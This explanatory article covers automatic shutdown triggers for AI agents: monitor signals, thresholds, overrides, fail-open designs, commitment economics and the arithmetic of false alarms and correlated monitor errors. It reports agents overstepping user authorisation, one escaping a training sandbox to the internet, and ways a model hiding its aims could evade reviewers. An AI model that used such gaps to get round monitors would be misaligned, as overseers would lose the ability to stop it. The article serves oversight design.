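# Automatic shutdown triggers for AI systems and how they fail

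## What an automatic shutdown trigger is

An automatic shutdown trigger, also commonly called a tripwire, is a rule set in advance that pauses or stops an AI system when a monitor detects a specified behaviour. The monitor can be a group of people, but it is more often software, often a second AI model. Triggers matter most for AI agents, which carry out tasks by running commands, editing files and sending requests over a network, because an agent can do damage before a person notices.

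Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a small automatic shutdown trigger. Suppose a developer asks Codex to find out why a program's tests are failing. Codex works in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer where it can read files and edit certain folders but can't access the network. Partway through the job, it tries to send the test logs to an outside website. The sandbox blocks the attempt, and Codex requests permission to go ahead. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a setup in which this request goes to a separate AI agent, the reviewer, instead of the developer. The reviewer gets a compact record of the session and the exact request, and it refuses. Codex receives the reason, along with instructions not to seek the same result through a workaround and to either find a materially safer method or stop and ask the user. If the reviewer refuses three requests in a row, the software shows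 a warning and aborts the turn, which is the work Codex does in response to one message from the user.

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a similar case at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and a rival coding agent called Claude Code. When a report failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The automatic check blocked this and prompted the user to choose what to do next.

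### The parts of a trigger

Every trigger needs a signal for its monitor to watch. In Codex the signal is a request to cross the sandbox boundary, and commands that stay inside the sandbox run without review. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative count from OpenAI's own use of the tool. Out of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused 7. After four of the refusals Codex continued by a safer route, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

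The threshold is the level of suspicion at which the trigger fires. Codex has two thresholds. A request has to look bad enough for the reviewer to refuse it, and then the refusals have to reach three in a row or ten among the last fifty reviews in the same turn. Any other outcome resets the count of consecutive refusals, so the count over fifty reviews covers an agent whose refused requests are scattered among permitted ones. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar rule for Claude Code, with limits of three refusals in a row or twenty in a session.

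The action is what the trigger does when it fires. In both products, a single refusal blocks one step, and only repeated refusals cause a larger halt. Anthropic's engineers chose this design because they expected the check to be wrong sometimes. If every mistaken refusal ended the session, long tasks would rarely finish. Instead, the agent usually needs only one retry after a mistaken refusal. When refusals reach the limit, Claude Code stops the model and alerts the user. In a run with no user, it terminates the process.

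An override is a human decision to cancel, delay or reverse a halt. Codex lets the user pick an action from a list of recent refusals and approve a single retry of that exact action. The retry still goes through the reviewer, which receives the user's approval but can refuse again if the policy doesn't let users authorize that class of action. Claude Code has a category of "hard denies", such as sending secrets to an outside destination, that its checker should never approve. A user who wants such an action anyway has to leave the automatic mode or run the command by hand. Users within a company may have even less control. OpenAI (2026) describes settings for its own staff's use of Codex that administrators enforce and users cannot change.

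The last part is the restart, which designers can easily overlook. Someone has to decide whether the system may run again, and on what evidence. For a coding agent this is usually trivial, since the user reads the warning and types a new message. After repeated blocks, Claude Code goes back to asking the user about each action, so the work resumes under closer supervision. Restarting after a larger halt can take weeks of work, as it did when OpenAI paused a whole internal deployment in 2026.

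### What a trigger can watch and what it can stop

Actions are the most common signal. A command to delete a database looks much the same whatever the agent's reasoning was. Many current models also write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can check that text for signs of bad intentions. In Claude Code, Anthropic's checker receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, because a persuasive excuse ("the user implicitly approved this earlier") could lead the checker to a wrong decision. The checker did worse on the engineers' test of overeager actions when it was also given the agent's messages and the results of its commands. A version given only the commands missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had clearly asked for.

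Because of this choice, if an agent tries to cancel a job whose name the user never mentioned, the checker cannot tell whether the agent looked the name up or made it up. A monitor that reads only commands would also miss an agent whose commands all look harmless but whose reasoning shows a harmful plan. Anthropic therefore treats actions and reasoning as complementary signals, since an agent that conceals its reasoning can still be caught when an action breaks a rule, and one whose actions look harmless can still be caught when its reasoning reveals the plan.

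A third possible signal is the model's activations, the numbers a neural network computes on the way from its input to its output. Researchers can train a small classifier, known as a probe, to recognise patterns in activations that accompany a behaviour such as deception. This requires access to the model's internals, which a company has for its own models but its customers usually do not. A cruder signal is resource use, such as the number of machines an agent occupies, the money it spends or the data it sends out. Resource use is easy to measure, but it is weak evidence of purpose, since a legitimate experiment can use as much computing power as an illegitimate one.

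The mildest action a trigger can take is to block a single step. It can also pause a task. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that follows all of a long run, pauses the session when it detects signs that the model is getting around a restriction, and alerts the user, who can let the work continue if it was a false alarm. A trigger can also revoke credentials, the passwords and keys that an agent needs to reach other systems, which limits what the agent can do even if part of it keeps running. The most drastic action would be to stop every copy of a model.

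That last action is harder than it sounds because a strong AI system runs across many computers, with no single plug to pull, as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* points out. In 2024, the Center for a New American Security published a proposal to build the stop into the hardware, using chips that run only while they hold a valid authorisation. Current chips have versions of this technology, but these would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them.

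An action also has to happen in time. OpenAI's *Guardrails* documents a toolkit for building agents in which checks on the user's input run alongside the model by default, to avoid delay. The model may already have run some of its tools by the time such a check fires, so the halt prevents only later steps. Developers who care more about safety than speed can make the model wait for the check to finish.

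### False alarms, misses and broken triggers

A trigger can be wrong in two directions. A false alarm is a firing when nothing dangerous was happening, also called a false positive. A miss, or false negative, is dangerous behaviour that does not fire the trigger. If a monitor gives each action a suspicion score *s* and the trigger fires whenever *s* is at or above a threshold *t*, then:

- the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions with *s* ≥ *t*;
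- the miss rate is the share of dangerous actions with *s* < *t*.

Raising *t* lowers the false-alarm rate or leaves it unchanged, and raises the miss rate or leaves it unchanged, so lowering both requires a better monitor.

Claude Code's checker illustrates the tradeoff between wrongly blocking acceptable actions and missing ones that should be blocked. It has two stages: a fast filter told to err on the side of blocking, and a slower examination of whatever the filter flags. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff, the filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5%. Adding the slower stage cut that to 0.4%, but raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on a set of 52 real overeager actions, in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. Because the set is so small, the 17% is a rough figure. In most of the misses the engineers examined, the checker had correctly recognised the danger,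 such as a deletion, but misjudged whether something the user said earlier amounted to consent.

Other misses happen because the behaviour never reaches the monitor, so changing the threshold would not help. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the Codex reviewer does not protect against a model that strategically hides its aims, since such a model could act entirely within the sandbox, where nothing is reviewed, or make a request that looks benign.

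The trigger itself can also break. A fail-closed design stops the AI if the trigger fails, while a fail-open design lets it continue. Products' names for these settings can mislead. In the software library that OpenAI's *Quickstart* introduces, the default setting is called "fail-safe". Under this setting, a check that cannot run, perhaps because someone mistyped the name of the model that performs it, returns the same result as a check that ran and found nothing, so the application continues. A stricter setting, "fail-secure", raises an error instead. Keeping a customer's application running is a reasonable priority for a shopping assistant but a poor one for an agent with access to a power station.

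By contrast, if Claude Code's automatic checker is unavailable when a session is due to start in automatic mode, the session starts in manual mode, where the agent must ask before most edits, commands and network requests, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. The agent does not stop, but it loses the freedom that depended on the checker.

### Triggers, switches and capability thresholds

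People use "tripwire" and "kill switch" to mean several different arrangements, which causes much confusion about whether AI companies have a shutdown mechanism.

An automatic shutdown trigger is a rule, written in advance, that specifies a behaviour and the halt that follows if it occurs, without a fresh decision. With a kill switch, a person decides at the time. For example, MuleSoft, a software company owned by Salesforce, sells a product named Agent Kill Switch that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a customer's entire account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs. A trigger might take the same actions, but a kill switch depends on the operator noticing the problem, judging it serious and acting, possibly under pressure from colleagues who want the work finished.

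OpenAI used both a switch and a trigger with its long-running model in 2026. Staff observed unwanted behaviour during limited internal use and chose to pause access to the model, which was a switch. Before restoring limited access, they built new tests from the failures they had seen, trained the model further, and replayed earlier situations with new safeguards in place. One of those safeguards, the monitor that can pause a session by itself, is a trigger. OpenAI has since adopted a mixed form, in which responders must pause an agent's activity unless they identify the alert as a false alarm within 30 minutes.

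A capability threshold differs from an automatic shutdown trigger because it relies on a company to act rather than on software to halt the model. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, uses "tripwire" for an ability that would make a model seriously dangerous without strong safeguards, such as the ability to guide a non-expert through making and releasing a biological weapon. The tripwire is part of an if-then commitment, in which a company promises to have certain protections in place if a model has the ability, and to delay the model if necessary. The evidence comes from tests of what the model can do. A model can therefore cross a capability threshold without misbehaving, while a much weaker model can set off a behavioural trigger by mistakenly deleting the wrong folder.

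### Where the idea came from

Researchers first proposed tripwires for AI as a precaution against machines far more intelligent than people. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, examined ways of controlling an "Oracle AI", a system that acts in the world only by answering questions, and found that even this narrow design presents considerable challenges. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, treated tripwires as a separate method among those that limit what an AI can do rather than shape what it wants. *Superintelligence 13*, part of an online reading group's guide to the book, explains that developers run tests the system does not know about and turn it off if a result falls outside limits they have set. The tests might concern its behaviour, its abilities or the content of its processing. Developers could also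 add a "honey pot", a tempting opportunity that would lead an untrustworthy system to reveal itself.

The same guide raises the doubt, which still applies, that a tripwire seems only to stall a dangerous system without providing a way to use it safely. In the meantime, a less careful developer's unconstrained AI might overtake it. The guide adds that this could be too pessimistic, since a controlled system might do enough useful work to help people reach a more stable situation.

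Today's software uses the same word for mechanisms that are no longer secret. OpenAI publishes the policy that the Codex reviewer applies, and Codex receives the reason for each refusal. This openness makes sense if most refused actions come from overeagerness or misunderstanding, because an agent that knows why it was refused can often find an acceptable route, and Codex does so in more than half of cases. It makes less sense against the adversary that Bostrom had in mind, who could exploit an explanation of the rule.

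The term "tripwire" is now also used where the stakes are lower. In OpenAI's *Tripwires*, it refers to a mechanism that blocks a program's execution when a check on a request or a reply detects a violation. A developer can suppress the block with one setting and handle the violation differently. One example in OpenAI's agent toolkit is a tripwire that halts a customer-support agent if its answer contains any mathematics.

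## Why commit in advance, and what makes the commitment credible

A company with a kill switch can halt its AI system whenever an automatic trigger would have, and can also keep it running when halting would be a mistake, so it isn't obvious why the company would want the trigger instead. Economists once reasoned the same way about central banks. *Rules versus discretion in monetary policy* recounts that until 1977, discretion seemed better than any fixed rule, because a policymaker who liked what a rule prescribed could choose to do it.

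That argument assumes that whoever decides when an alarm goes off will still want what they wanted beforehand. Suppose a monitor flags a training run three days before a launch. The evidence is ambiguous, a rival is about to release a similar model, and the engineers on call know they will be blamed for a delay. The company's managers could have foreseen all of this months earlier, and they would probably have agreed then that none of it was a good reason to ignore an alarm.

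Some reasons for carrying on are more respectable. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, in *An Alien Mind* (2026), calls the need to build defences against other AI the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. He also warns against letting it become "an excuse for recklessness". A company can make this argument at every alarm, and if it hasn't decided in advance how much weight the argument should get, it may carry on every time.

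Pre-commitment means giving up in advance some of one's freedom to decide later. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as binding oneself to a course of action so that going back on it is impossible or costly. The commitment is credible when others believe the actor will follow through. Even a sincere promise isn't a commitment in this sense if a company can withdraw it at no cost.

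### Plans that people abandon when the time comes

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) describes a government that doesn't want anyone to build houses in a flood plain. The government announces that it will not build dams there, and if people believed the announcement, they would stay away. But they can see that once the houses are standing, protecting them will be the government's best choice. So they build, and the army's engineers then put up the dams. Kydland and Prescott, both economists, say that policymakers should lose their discretion because doing what is best in the current situation leads to the worse outcome, not because policymakers are "stupid or evil".

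The mathematics is short. Suppose there are two periods. Let *x*₁ be what people do in the first period, π₂ the policy the government follows in the second, and *S* a measure of how well things turn out. People look ahead, so *x*₁ depends on what they expect π₂ to be. Write *D* for the effect on *S* of a small change in π₂ when *x*₁ stays fixed, and *E* for the effect on *S* of a small change in *x*₁. Then:

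- a government that waits until the second period chooses π₂ so that *D* = 0;
- a government that can bind itself at the start chooses π₂ so that *D* + (∂*x*₁/∂π₂) × *E* = 0.

The extra term is the effect of the later policy on people's earlier behaviour. A government that waits to choose its policy leaves this term out, because by then the houses have either been built or not. It would choose the same policy in advance as it would later only if expectations about π₂ don't affect *x*₁, or if *x*₁ doesn't affect the outcome.

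For a shutdown trigger, π₂ is what managers do when the alarm goes off, and *x*₁ is what their engineers do in the months before. A team that expects managers to waive the halt has less reason to spend time making its training run safe. Once it has spent most of a year's budget on a badly secured run, waiving the halt will look like the sensible choice. Knowing that the halt will be enforced gives the team a reason to do the safety work first. This benefit depends on people being able to prevent the alarm, so it is much weaker for failures that nobody could have anticipated.

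Thomas Schelling, also an economist, had reached a related idea by studying bargaining. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956), later a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), argues that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". Suppose a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. Saying "$16,000 is my limit" achieves little, because the seller knows it isn't true. But if the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, the limit becomes real, and he only has to show the seller the contract.

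Schelling also mentions trucks with signs saying that the driver does not control the alarm and lock. The sign protects the driver, since a robber gains nothing by threatening someone who can't open the door. An engineer who can't cancel a halt has the same protection against pressure from an impatient manager.

### A worked example

Suppose an alarm goes off, and halting the system would cost the company $10 million, while continuing would cause an expected $30 million in harm. Halting is better when everyone's losses are counted. But the company bears only a fifth of the harm, or $6 million, and other people bear the rest. The company therefore carries on, because its share of the harm is less than the cost of halting.

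A penalty *F* for ignoring the alarm raises the cost of carrying on to 6 + *F*, so the company halts if *F* is above 4. If the enforcer catches only half of the ignored alarms, *F* has to be above 8 to have the same effect.

The company is worse off by 4 on its own accounts each time the penalty makes it halt, but it may still have reasons to agree to the penalty. It may have founders who care about the whole 30 and don't trust their successors, or their own future selves, to do the same. Or it may want something from people who will only deal with a company that halts, such as a hospital deciding whether to give the company's agent access to patient records. If there is a one in ten chance of such an alarm in a given year, the commitment costs the company an average of 0.4 a year, and the hospital's business could easily be worth more. But the company gets that business before it faces the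 alarm. Unless the company would lose something by breaking its word, carrying on will still cost it 6 and halting will cost it 10, and the hospital can predict this.

An expected harm of 30 could be a 30% chance of a harm of 100. Let *p* be the chance of this harm if the company carries on. If everyone's losses count, halting is worthwhile when 100*p* is more than 10, which means *p* is above 10%. The company bears 20 of the 100, so it halts only when 20*p* + *F* is more than 10.

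| Penalty for ignoring the alarm | The company halts when the chance of harm is |
|---|---|
| 0 | above 50% |
| 4 | above 30% |
| 8 | above 10% |
| more than 10 | anything, even zero |

With no penalty, the company ignores alarms that have between a 10% and 50% chance of being real, though it should act on them. A penalty of 8 makes it halt exactly when it should. Above 10, it halts even for alarms it knows to be false, because the penalty applies even if it proves the alarm false. The penalty can therefore be too high or too low, so whoever sets it needs to know roughly what a halt costs and how much of the harm the company would bear.

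### What can bind a company

The most direct way to make the commitment credible is to remove the override, as a bank does with a time lock on its vault, so that nobody can be persuaded or threatened into using it. But then nobody can step in when an alarm is false or the rule was badly written. Removing the override completely is also hard, because whoever maintains the software can usually change it. A fail-closed design at least prevents people from escaping a halt by breaking the stopping system. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that stops a model's output if the system itself goes down, although in normal operation it waits for a decision to intervene.

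A more permanent lock is riskier. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which considers how the United States could guarantee restraint in its use of advanced AI, points out that a method for locking in an AI system's behaviour indefinitely could also lock in badly chosen or malicious principles. It would also suppress people's ability to modify the system's goals, an ability many consider necessary for preventing accidents.

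A company can instead give the override to an outsider, such as an auditor or a regulator, who has no launch date to meet. Pachocki wants auditors, government agencies or international bodies to enforce minimum safety standards. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that becomes necessary. But outsiders know less about the system, and they need access to confidential material and staff on call at all hours.

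Third parties can also give in to pressure. Schelling notes that the seller of the house could offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet and threaten to sell for $16,000 otherwise, which would leave the third party with nothing. An auditor paid by the company is open to similar pressure. Schelling's remedy is to bet with so many people that bringing them all into the negotiation costs too much. For an AI company, this could mean requiring several independent bodies to agree before anyone lifts a halt.

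Penalties leave the decision to shut down with the company, which is useful when the company knows something the rule's author didn't. But they also give the company a reason to reduce the number of alarms, which it can do by monitoring less closely. A fine also deters little when the possible harm is far larger than the company's assets, because the company can't pay more than it has.

Making the promise public is easy and puts the company's reputation at stake, but Schelling points out that this works only if other people can see both the promise and what happened afterwards. Outsiders often see the promise and never learn that an alarm went off. Reporting every alarm would fix this, but it would also expose security weaknesses and cause some embarrassment over false alarms.

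The wording matters too, because a vague promise is easy to reinterpret. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes xAI's commitment that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable". It is hard to think of anything xAI could do that would clearly break this commitment. Kydland and Prescott recommend simple rules so that everyone notices when a policymaker departs from them. Schelling argues that a firm commitment usually rests on a principle, since nobody can explain why they would hold out for $2.07½ and not $2.02¼. By the same logic, "halt if the agent disables its own monitoring" should be easier to defend under pressure than "halt if the suspicion score reaches 0.83".

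Even a clear promise is a weak constraint if the company can rewrite it. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the "critical" threshold in its safety framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI was rewriting that framework at the time. It may have had good reasons, since most of the document dated from 2023, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a change improves the rules or lets the company avoid them. Kydland and Prescott suggest that the legislature set economic policy rules that take effect only after two years. Two years would be far too long in AI, but a delay of a few weeks might be enough to stop a company from changing a rule to get around an alarm that has already gone off. Kydland and Prescott would also allow faster changes in emergencies, which would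 be a large loophole here because a serious alarm is an emergency almost by definition.

The last method is a default-to-pause rule, which puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes such a rule for the most serious alerts. The system is paused unless the safety, security and research teams find conclusive grounds within 30 minutes for calling the alert false. Without such a rule, the system normally keeps running while people disagree or look for the right person to ask. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reports on an agent that reached the internet from a training sandbox and ran for 2.5 hours.

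The drawbacks are a pause for every false alarm that takes longer than half an hour to clear up and the expense of keeping qualified people on call. OpenAI's version also relies on the same people to judge what counts as conclusive and to pause the activity. If software paused the activity automatically at the deadline, it would be harder for anyone to argue their way out of a pause.

### The case for discretion

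The best argument against binding rules is that they stop people from acting on information that is available only once an alarm goes off. This includes which files the agent opened, whether a developer had asked it to open them, and whether somebody was running a test.

In the worked example, where each alarm means a 30% chance of a harm of 100, halting every time costs 10 per alarm. If staff could find out the truth before any harm occurred, they would halt only in the 30% of cases where the danger was real, at an average cost of 3 per alarm. Good information also removes most of the conflict of interest. A company that knows the harm is coming expects to bear 20 of it, which is more than the 10 a halt costs, so it would halt even without the threat of a penalty. The temptation to ignore an alarm is therefore a problem mainly when the evidence stays ambiguous.

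Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, described an extreme form of automated retaliation in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), in a passage that a US Air Force magazine reprinted as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014). He imagined a device, costing perhaps $10 billion, that could destroy all human life. A computer would connect it to hundreds of sensors across the United States and set it off if five nuclear bombs exploded over the country. Apart from the risk of coding errors, this seems an ideal deterrent, since an enemy couldn't hope that the Americans would lose their nerve.

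Kahn described the machine in order to reject it. If it failed, it would kill everyone, with "no chance of human intervention, control, and final decision". He had worried that some colonel might draw up requirements for one, and was surprised by how unanimously people rejected the idea. They were right to reject it, given that American and Soviet warning systems later reported attacks that weren't happening.

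A Hudson Institute paper lists the six qualities Kahn wanted in a deterrent. Two of them, being inexorable and being controllable, are hard to combine. Shutdown triggers have the same difficulty on a smaller scale, because an override that lets someone cancel a mistaken halt also lets them cancel a correct one.

### When a rule beats discretion

An AI shutdown, unlike the doomsday machine's response, can usually be undone. If a trigger wrongly stops a coding agent, someone loses an afternoon's work. This makes full automation much easier to justify than it was for Kahn's machine, at least for systems that nobody urgently depends on. But if an AI system is helping to run a power grid or a hospital ward, a sudden stop could itself hurt people, so someone with current information should probably have the final say.

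Rules work best when the person deciding would bear little of the harm, the evidence is unlikely to become clear in time, and someone can describe the dangerous behaviour precisely in advance. They also work better when other people will act on what they expect the company to do. Discretion works better when most alarms are false and staff can check them quickly, or when the situation is so new that any rule written beforehand would probably be wrong.

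Often the best arrangement is to follow a fixed rule for the first hour and let staff decide after that. Suppose a short automatic pause causes a loss of 1 and gives staff enough time to find out whether the danger is real. The average loss per alarm is then 4, made up of 1 for the pause and 3 for the halts that turn out to be necessary. The average loss is 10 if the system is halted fully every time and 30 if it is left running. Investigating without a pause would reduce the loss to 3, but only if no harm occurs before the investigation finishes.

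Committing to a pause in advance moves the temptation to the decision to restart. If the investigation ends with the chance of harm still between 10% and 50%, the company will want to resume and everyone else will want it not to. So the company has to commit in advance both to the pause and to the evidence it will need for a restart.

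## The arithmetic of false alarms and missed detections

The probability that an alarm is correct depends on how common dangerous runs are. When they are very rare, even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms, because the small fraction of harmless runs it wrongly flags still outnumbers the dangerous runs it catches.

Suppose an AI agent carries out a million runs, 10 of which are dangerous. A monitor detects 90% of dangerous runs and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. It catches 9 dangerous runs but also flags about 1,000 harmless ones. The shutdown trigger therefore fires about 1,009 times, and 9 of those activations are correct, a precision of about 0.9%.

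More generally, let *b* be the base rate, *d* the detection rate (the share of dangerous runs that the monitor flags) and *f* the false-alarm rate. Then:

- precision = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

The numerator is the share of all runs that are dangerous and set off the trigger. The denominator is the share of all runs that set it off, dangerous or not.

Perfect detection would barely improve precision, since only 10 of 1,010 firings would be correct, or about 1%. Cutting the false-alarm rate by 90% would raise precision to about 8%. Axelsson (2000) reached the same conclusion about software that watches computer systems for intruders in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He imagined a small site that logs a million records a day, about 20 of which come from real intrusions. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, only about 2% of alarms would be real even if the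 software caught every intrusion. For 66% of alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.001%. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that most machine-learning detectors still had false-alarm rates of around 1%, and that 0.1% was a rare exception.

For AI agents, a false alarm rate of 0.1% per run may be optimistic, because many monitors check every action. If a run has 100 actions and the monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless actions, about 9.5% of harmless runs will contain at least one false alarm, assuming the errors are independent. At 0.4%, the rate for Claude Code's two-stage checker, about a third of harmless runs would contain one.

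The base rate is the hardest of the three numbers to find out, and precision depends heavily on it. If 1 run in 100 were dangerous, the same monitor would have a precision of 90%. In a laboratory test where half the runs are dangerous, its precision would be 99.9%. A precision figure that a company quotes from such a test is therefore almost no guide to the share of alarms that will be correct in ordinary use.

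A monitor with a precision of 0.9% is still useful. The chance that a given run is dangerous is 1 in 100,000 before an alarm and about 1 in 112 after one. Only one of the roughly 999,000 runs that set off no alarm is dangerous.

### When a halt is worth its cost

Whether a 0.9% chance of danger justifies a halt depends on the stakes. Let *C* be the cost of a needless halt, *H* the harm that a needed halt prevents, after subtracting what the halt itself costs, and *p* the probability of danger. On average, halting gains *pH* and loses (1 − *p*)*C*. It is worthwhile when:

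- *pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as *p* > *C*/(*C* + *H*)

The same rule applied to the company that had to weigh a halt costing 10 against a possible harm of 100. Its *C* was 10 and its *H* was 90, so the cut-off was 10%.

If *H* is 1,000 times *C*, the cut-off is about 0.1%, and the company should halt at every alarm even though more than 99% of them are false. The 9 correct halts save 9,000 times *C*, and the false ones cost 1,000 times *C*. If *H* is only 50 times *C*, the cut-off is about 2%, and the correct halts save 450 times *C*, less than the false ones cost. The trigger breaks even when *H* is about 111 times *C*.

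Doctors have used this rule since about the 1970s to decide whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) explains that treatment makes sense when the probability of disease is above 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and *H* is the net harm of treating a healthy one. *H* corresponds to *C* above. The paper adds that clinicians have not used the model widely because its thresholds have seemed implausibly far from those they apply in practice. AI companies may well have the same trouble, because few managers will be happy to stop work for an alarm that is wrong 99 times in 100, even when the calculation justifies stopping.

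The 0.9% is also an average, and some alarms are more likely to be correct than others. Suppose the 100 most suspicious of the 1,009 flagged runs include 8 of the 9 dangerous ones. Those 100 alarms have a precision of 8%, compared with about 0.1% for the other 909. With *H* at 50 times *C*, halting for every alarm loses money, but halting for the top 100 gains 400 times *C* and costs 92 times *C*. So the designer should raise the threshold until the least suspicious run that still causes a halt is just worth halting for.

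A company can also change *C*, by choosing a milder halt. Suppose that stopping a dangerous run prevents a harm of 10,000, before subtracting the cost of the halt, whichever way the trigger stops it:

| Halt | Cost if needless | Worthwhile when the chance of danger is |
|---|---|---|
| Block one step | 1 | above 0.01% |
| Pause the task | 50 | above 0.5% |
| Shut down every copy | 5,000 | above 50% |

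An alarm with a precision of 0.9% justifies a pause but is far too imprecise to justify a full shutdown. This is the argument for setting low thresholds for small, reversible halts and high thresholds for large ones. The table slightly overstates the benefit of small halts, because an agent can often get around a single blocked step, so the block prevents less of the harm. If a block prevented only a hundredth of the harm, the precision needed to justify it would rise to about 1%, which is more than this alarm's 0.9%.

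A pause also gives staff time to investigate. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) gave doctors two thresholds for the probability of disease. Above the lower one a further test is worthwhile, and above the higher one they should treat without testing. A shutdown trigger can work the same way, pausing the agent at the lower threshold so that someone can look at the run, and shutting the system down immediately only when the evidence is already strong.

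### Two votes out of three

Another way to improve precision is to use several monitors and halt only when enough of them agree. Nuclear reactors use two-out-of-three voting in their protection systems. If three monitors make their errors independently, and each has the rates *d* and *f* from the example, then:

- the false-alarm rate of the vote is 3*f*²(1 − *f*) + *f*³ = 3*f*² − 2*f*³
- the detection rate of the vote is 3*d*²(1 − *d*) + *d*³ = 3*d*² − 2*d*³

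In each case, the first term covers the three ways exactly two monitors can flag the run, and the second covers all three flagging it. If *f* is 0.1% and *d* is 90%, the vote has a false-alarm rate of about 3 in a million and a detection rate of 97.2%.

| Rule | Dangerous runs caught (of 10) | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Any one of three | 10 | 3,000 | 0.3% |
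| Two of three | 9.7 | 3 | 76% |
| All three | 7.3 | almost none | almost 100% |

Two-out-of-three voting produces fewer false alarms and misses fewer dangerous runs than a single monitor. Requiring all three monitors to agree would remove the last few false alarms, but it would miss more than a quarter of the dangerous runs, and a single broken monitor could prevent every halt.

All of this depends on independence. Suppose that 5% of each monitor's errors are shared, meaning that all three monitors make them on the same run. Writing β for the shared fraction, the vote's false-alarm rate becomes approximately:

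- β*f* + 3((1 − β)*f*)²

The first term contributes 50 shared false alarms per million runs, and the second contributes about 3 independent ones. Precision falls from 76% to about 16%. Improving the independent part would now do little to raise it, because almost all the remaining false alarms are shared.

Engineers in the oil, gas and chemical industries use the beta-factor model to account for faults that affect several sensors at once. *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) derives the rate at which a two-out-of-three safety system will shut down a plant for no reason. If each sensor causes λ false trips an hour, a fraction β of those trips come from faults shared by all the sensors, and a faulty sensor takes *T* hours to restore, the rate is 6(1 − β)²λ²*T* + βλ. The first term is usually so small that engineers can drop it, leaving βλ.

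The shared fraction also tends to be larger than designers assume. In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. They estimated the shared fraction at 11% to 20%, depending on the equipment, where an industry handbook had assumed 5% to 7%. For gas detectors, their estimate was 15% and the handbook's was 7%. The failures they counted were misses, in which equipment would not have worked when needed, rather than false alarms. But if AI monitors shared 15% of their false alarms, precision in the example would drop to about 6%.

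### Why monitors make the same mistakes

Software doesn't corrode or freeze as a gas detector can, but monitors from different companies may still fail together. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested 27 versions of one program, each written independently by a different programmer or team. Several versions failed on the same input substantially more often than independence would predict. Some parts of a problem are harder than others, and people make mistakes in the same places.

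AI models have more in common than those programmers did, because companies train them on overlapping data with similar methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third for random guessing. Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies, so building a panel of monitors from the three best models tends to increase the errors they share.

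More recent models show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time on one test set, but the correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

A standard formula converts such a correlation into a number of independent votes. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they are worth:

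- *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 are worth about 1.4 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the same formula to nine models from seven families that judged how one sentence related to another. The nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Adding more judges would not help much, because the result cannot exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between judges. For this panel, that limit is about 2.6.

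When errors are rare, ρ roughly equals the shared fraction β. If three monitors' false alarms had a correlation of 0.56, two-out-of-three voting would produce about 560 false alarms per million runs, and precision would be under 2%, hardly better than a single monitor's 0.9%. This is a rough guess, because Hossain and colleagues' judges were comparing answers and were wrong in 7% to 9% of cases, not 0.1%. Monitors' rare false alarms may not be correlated to the same degree, but there is even less support for assuming that they are independent.

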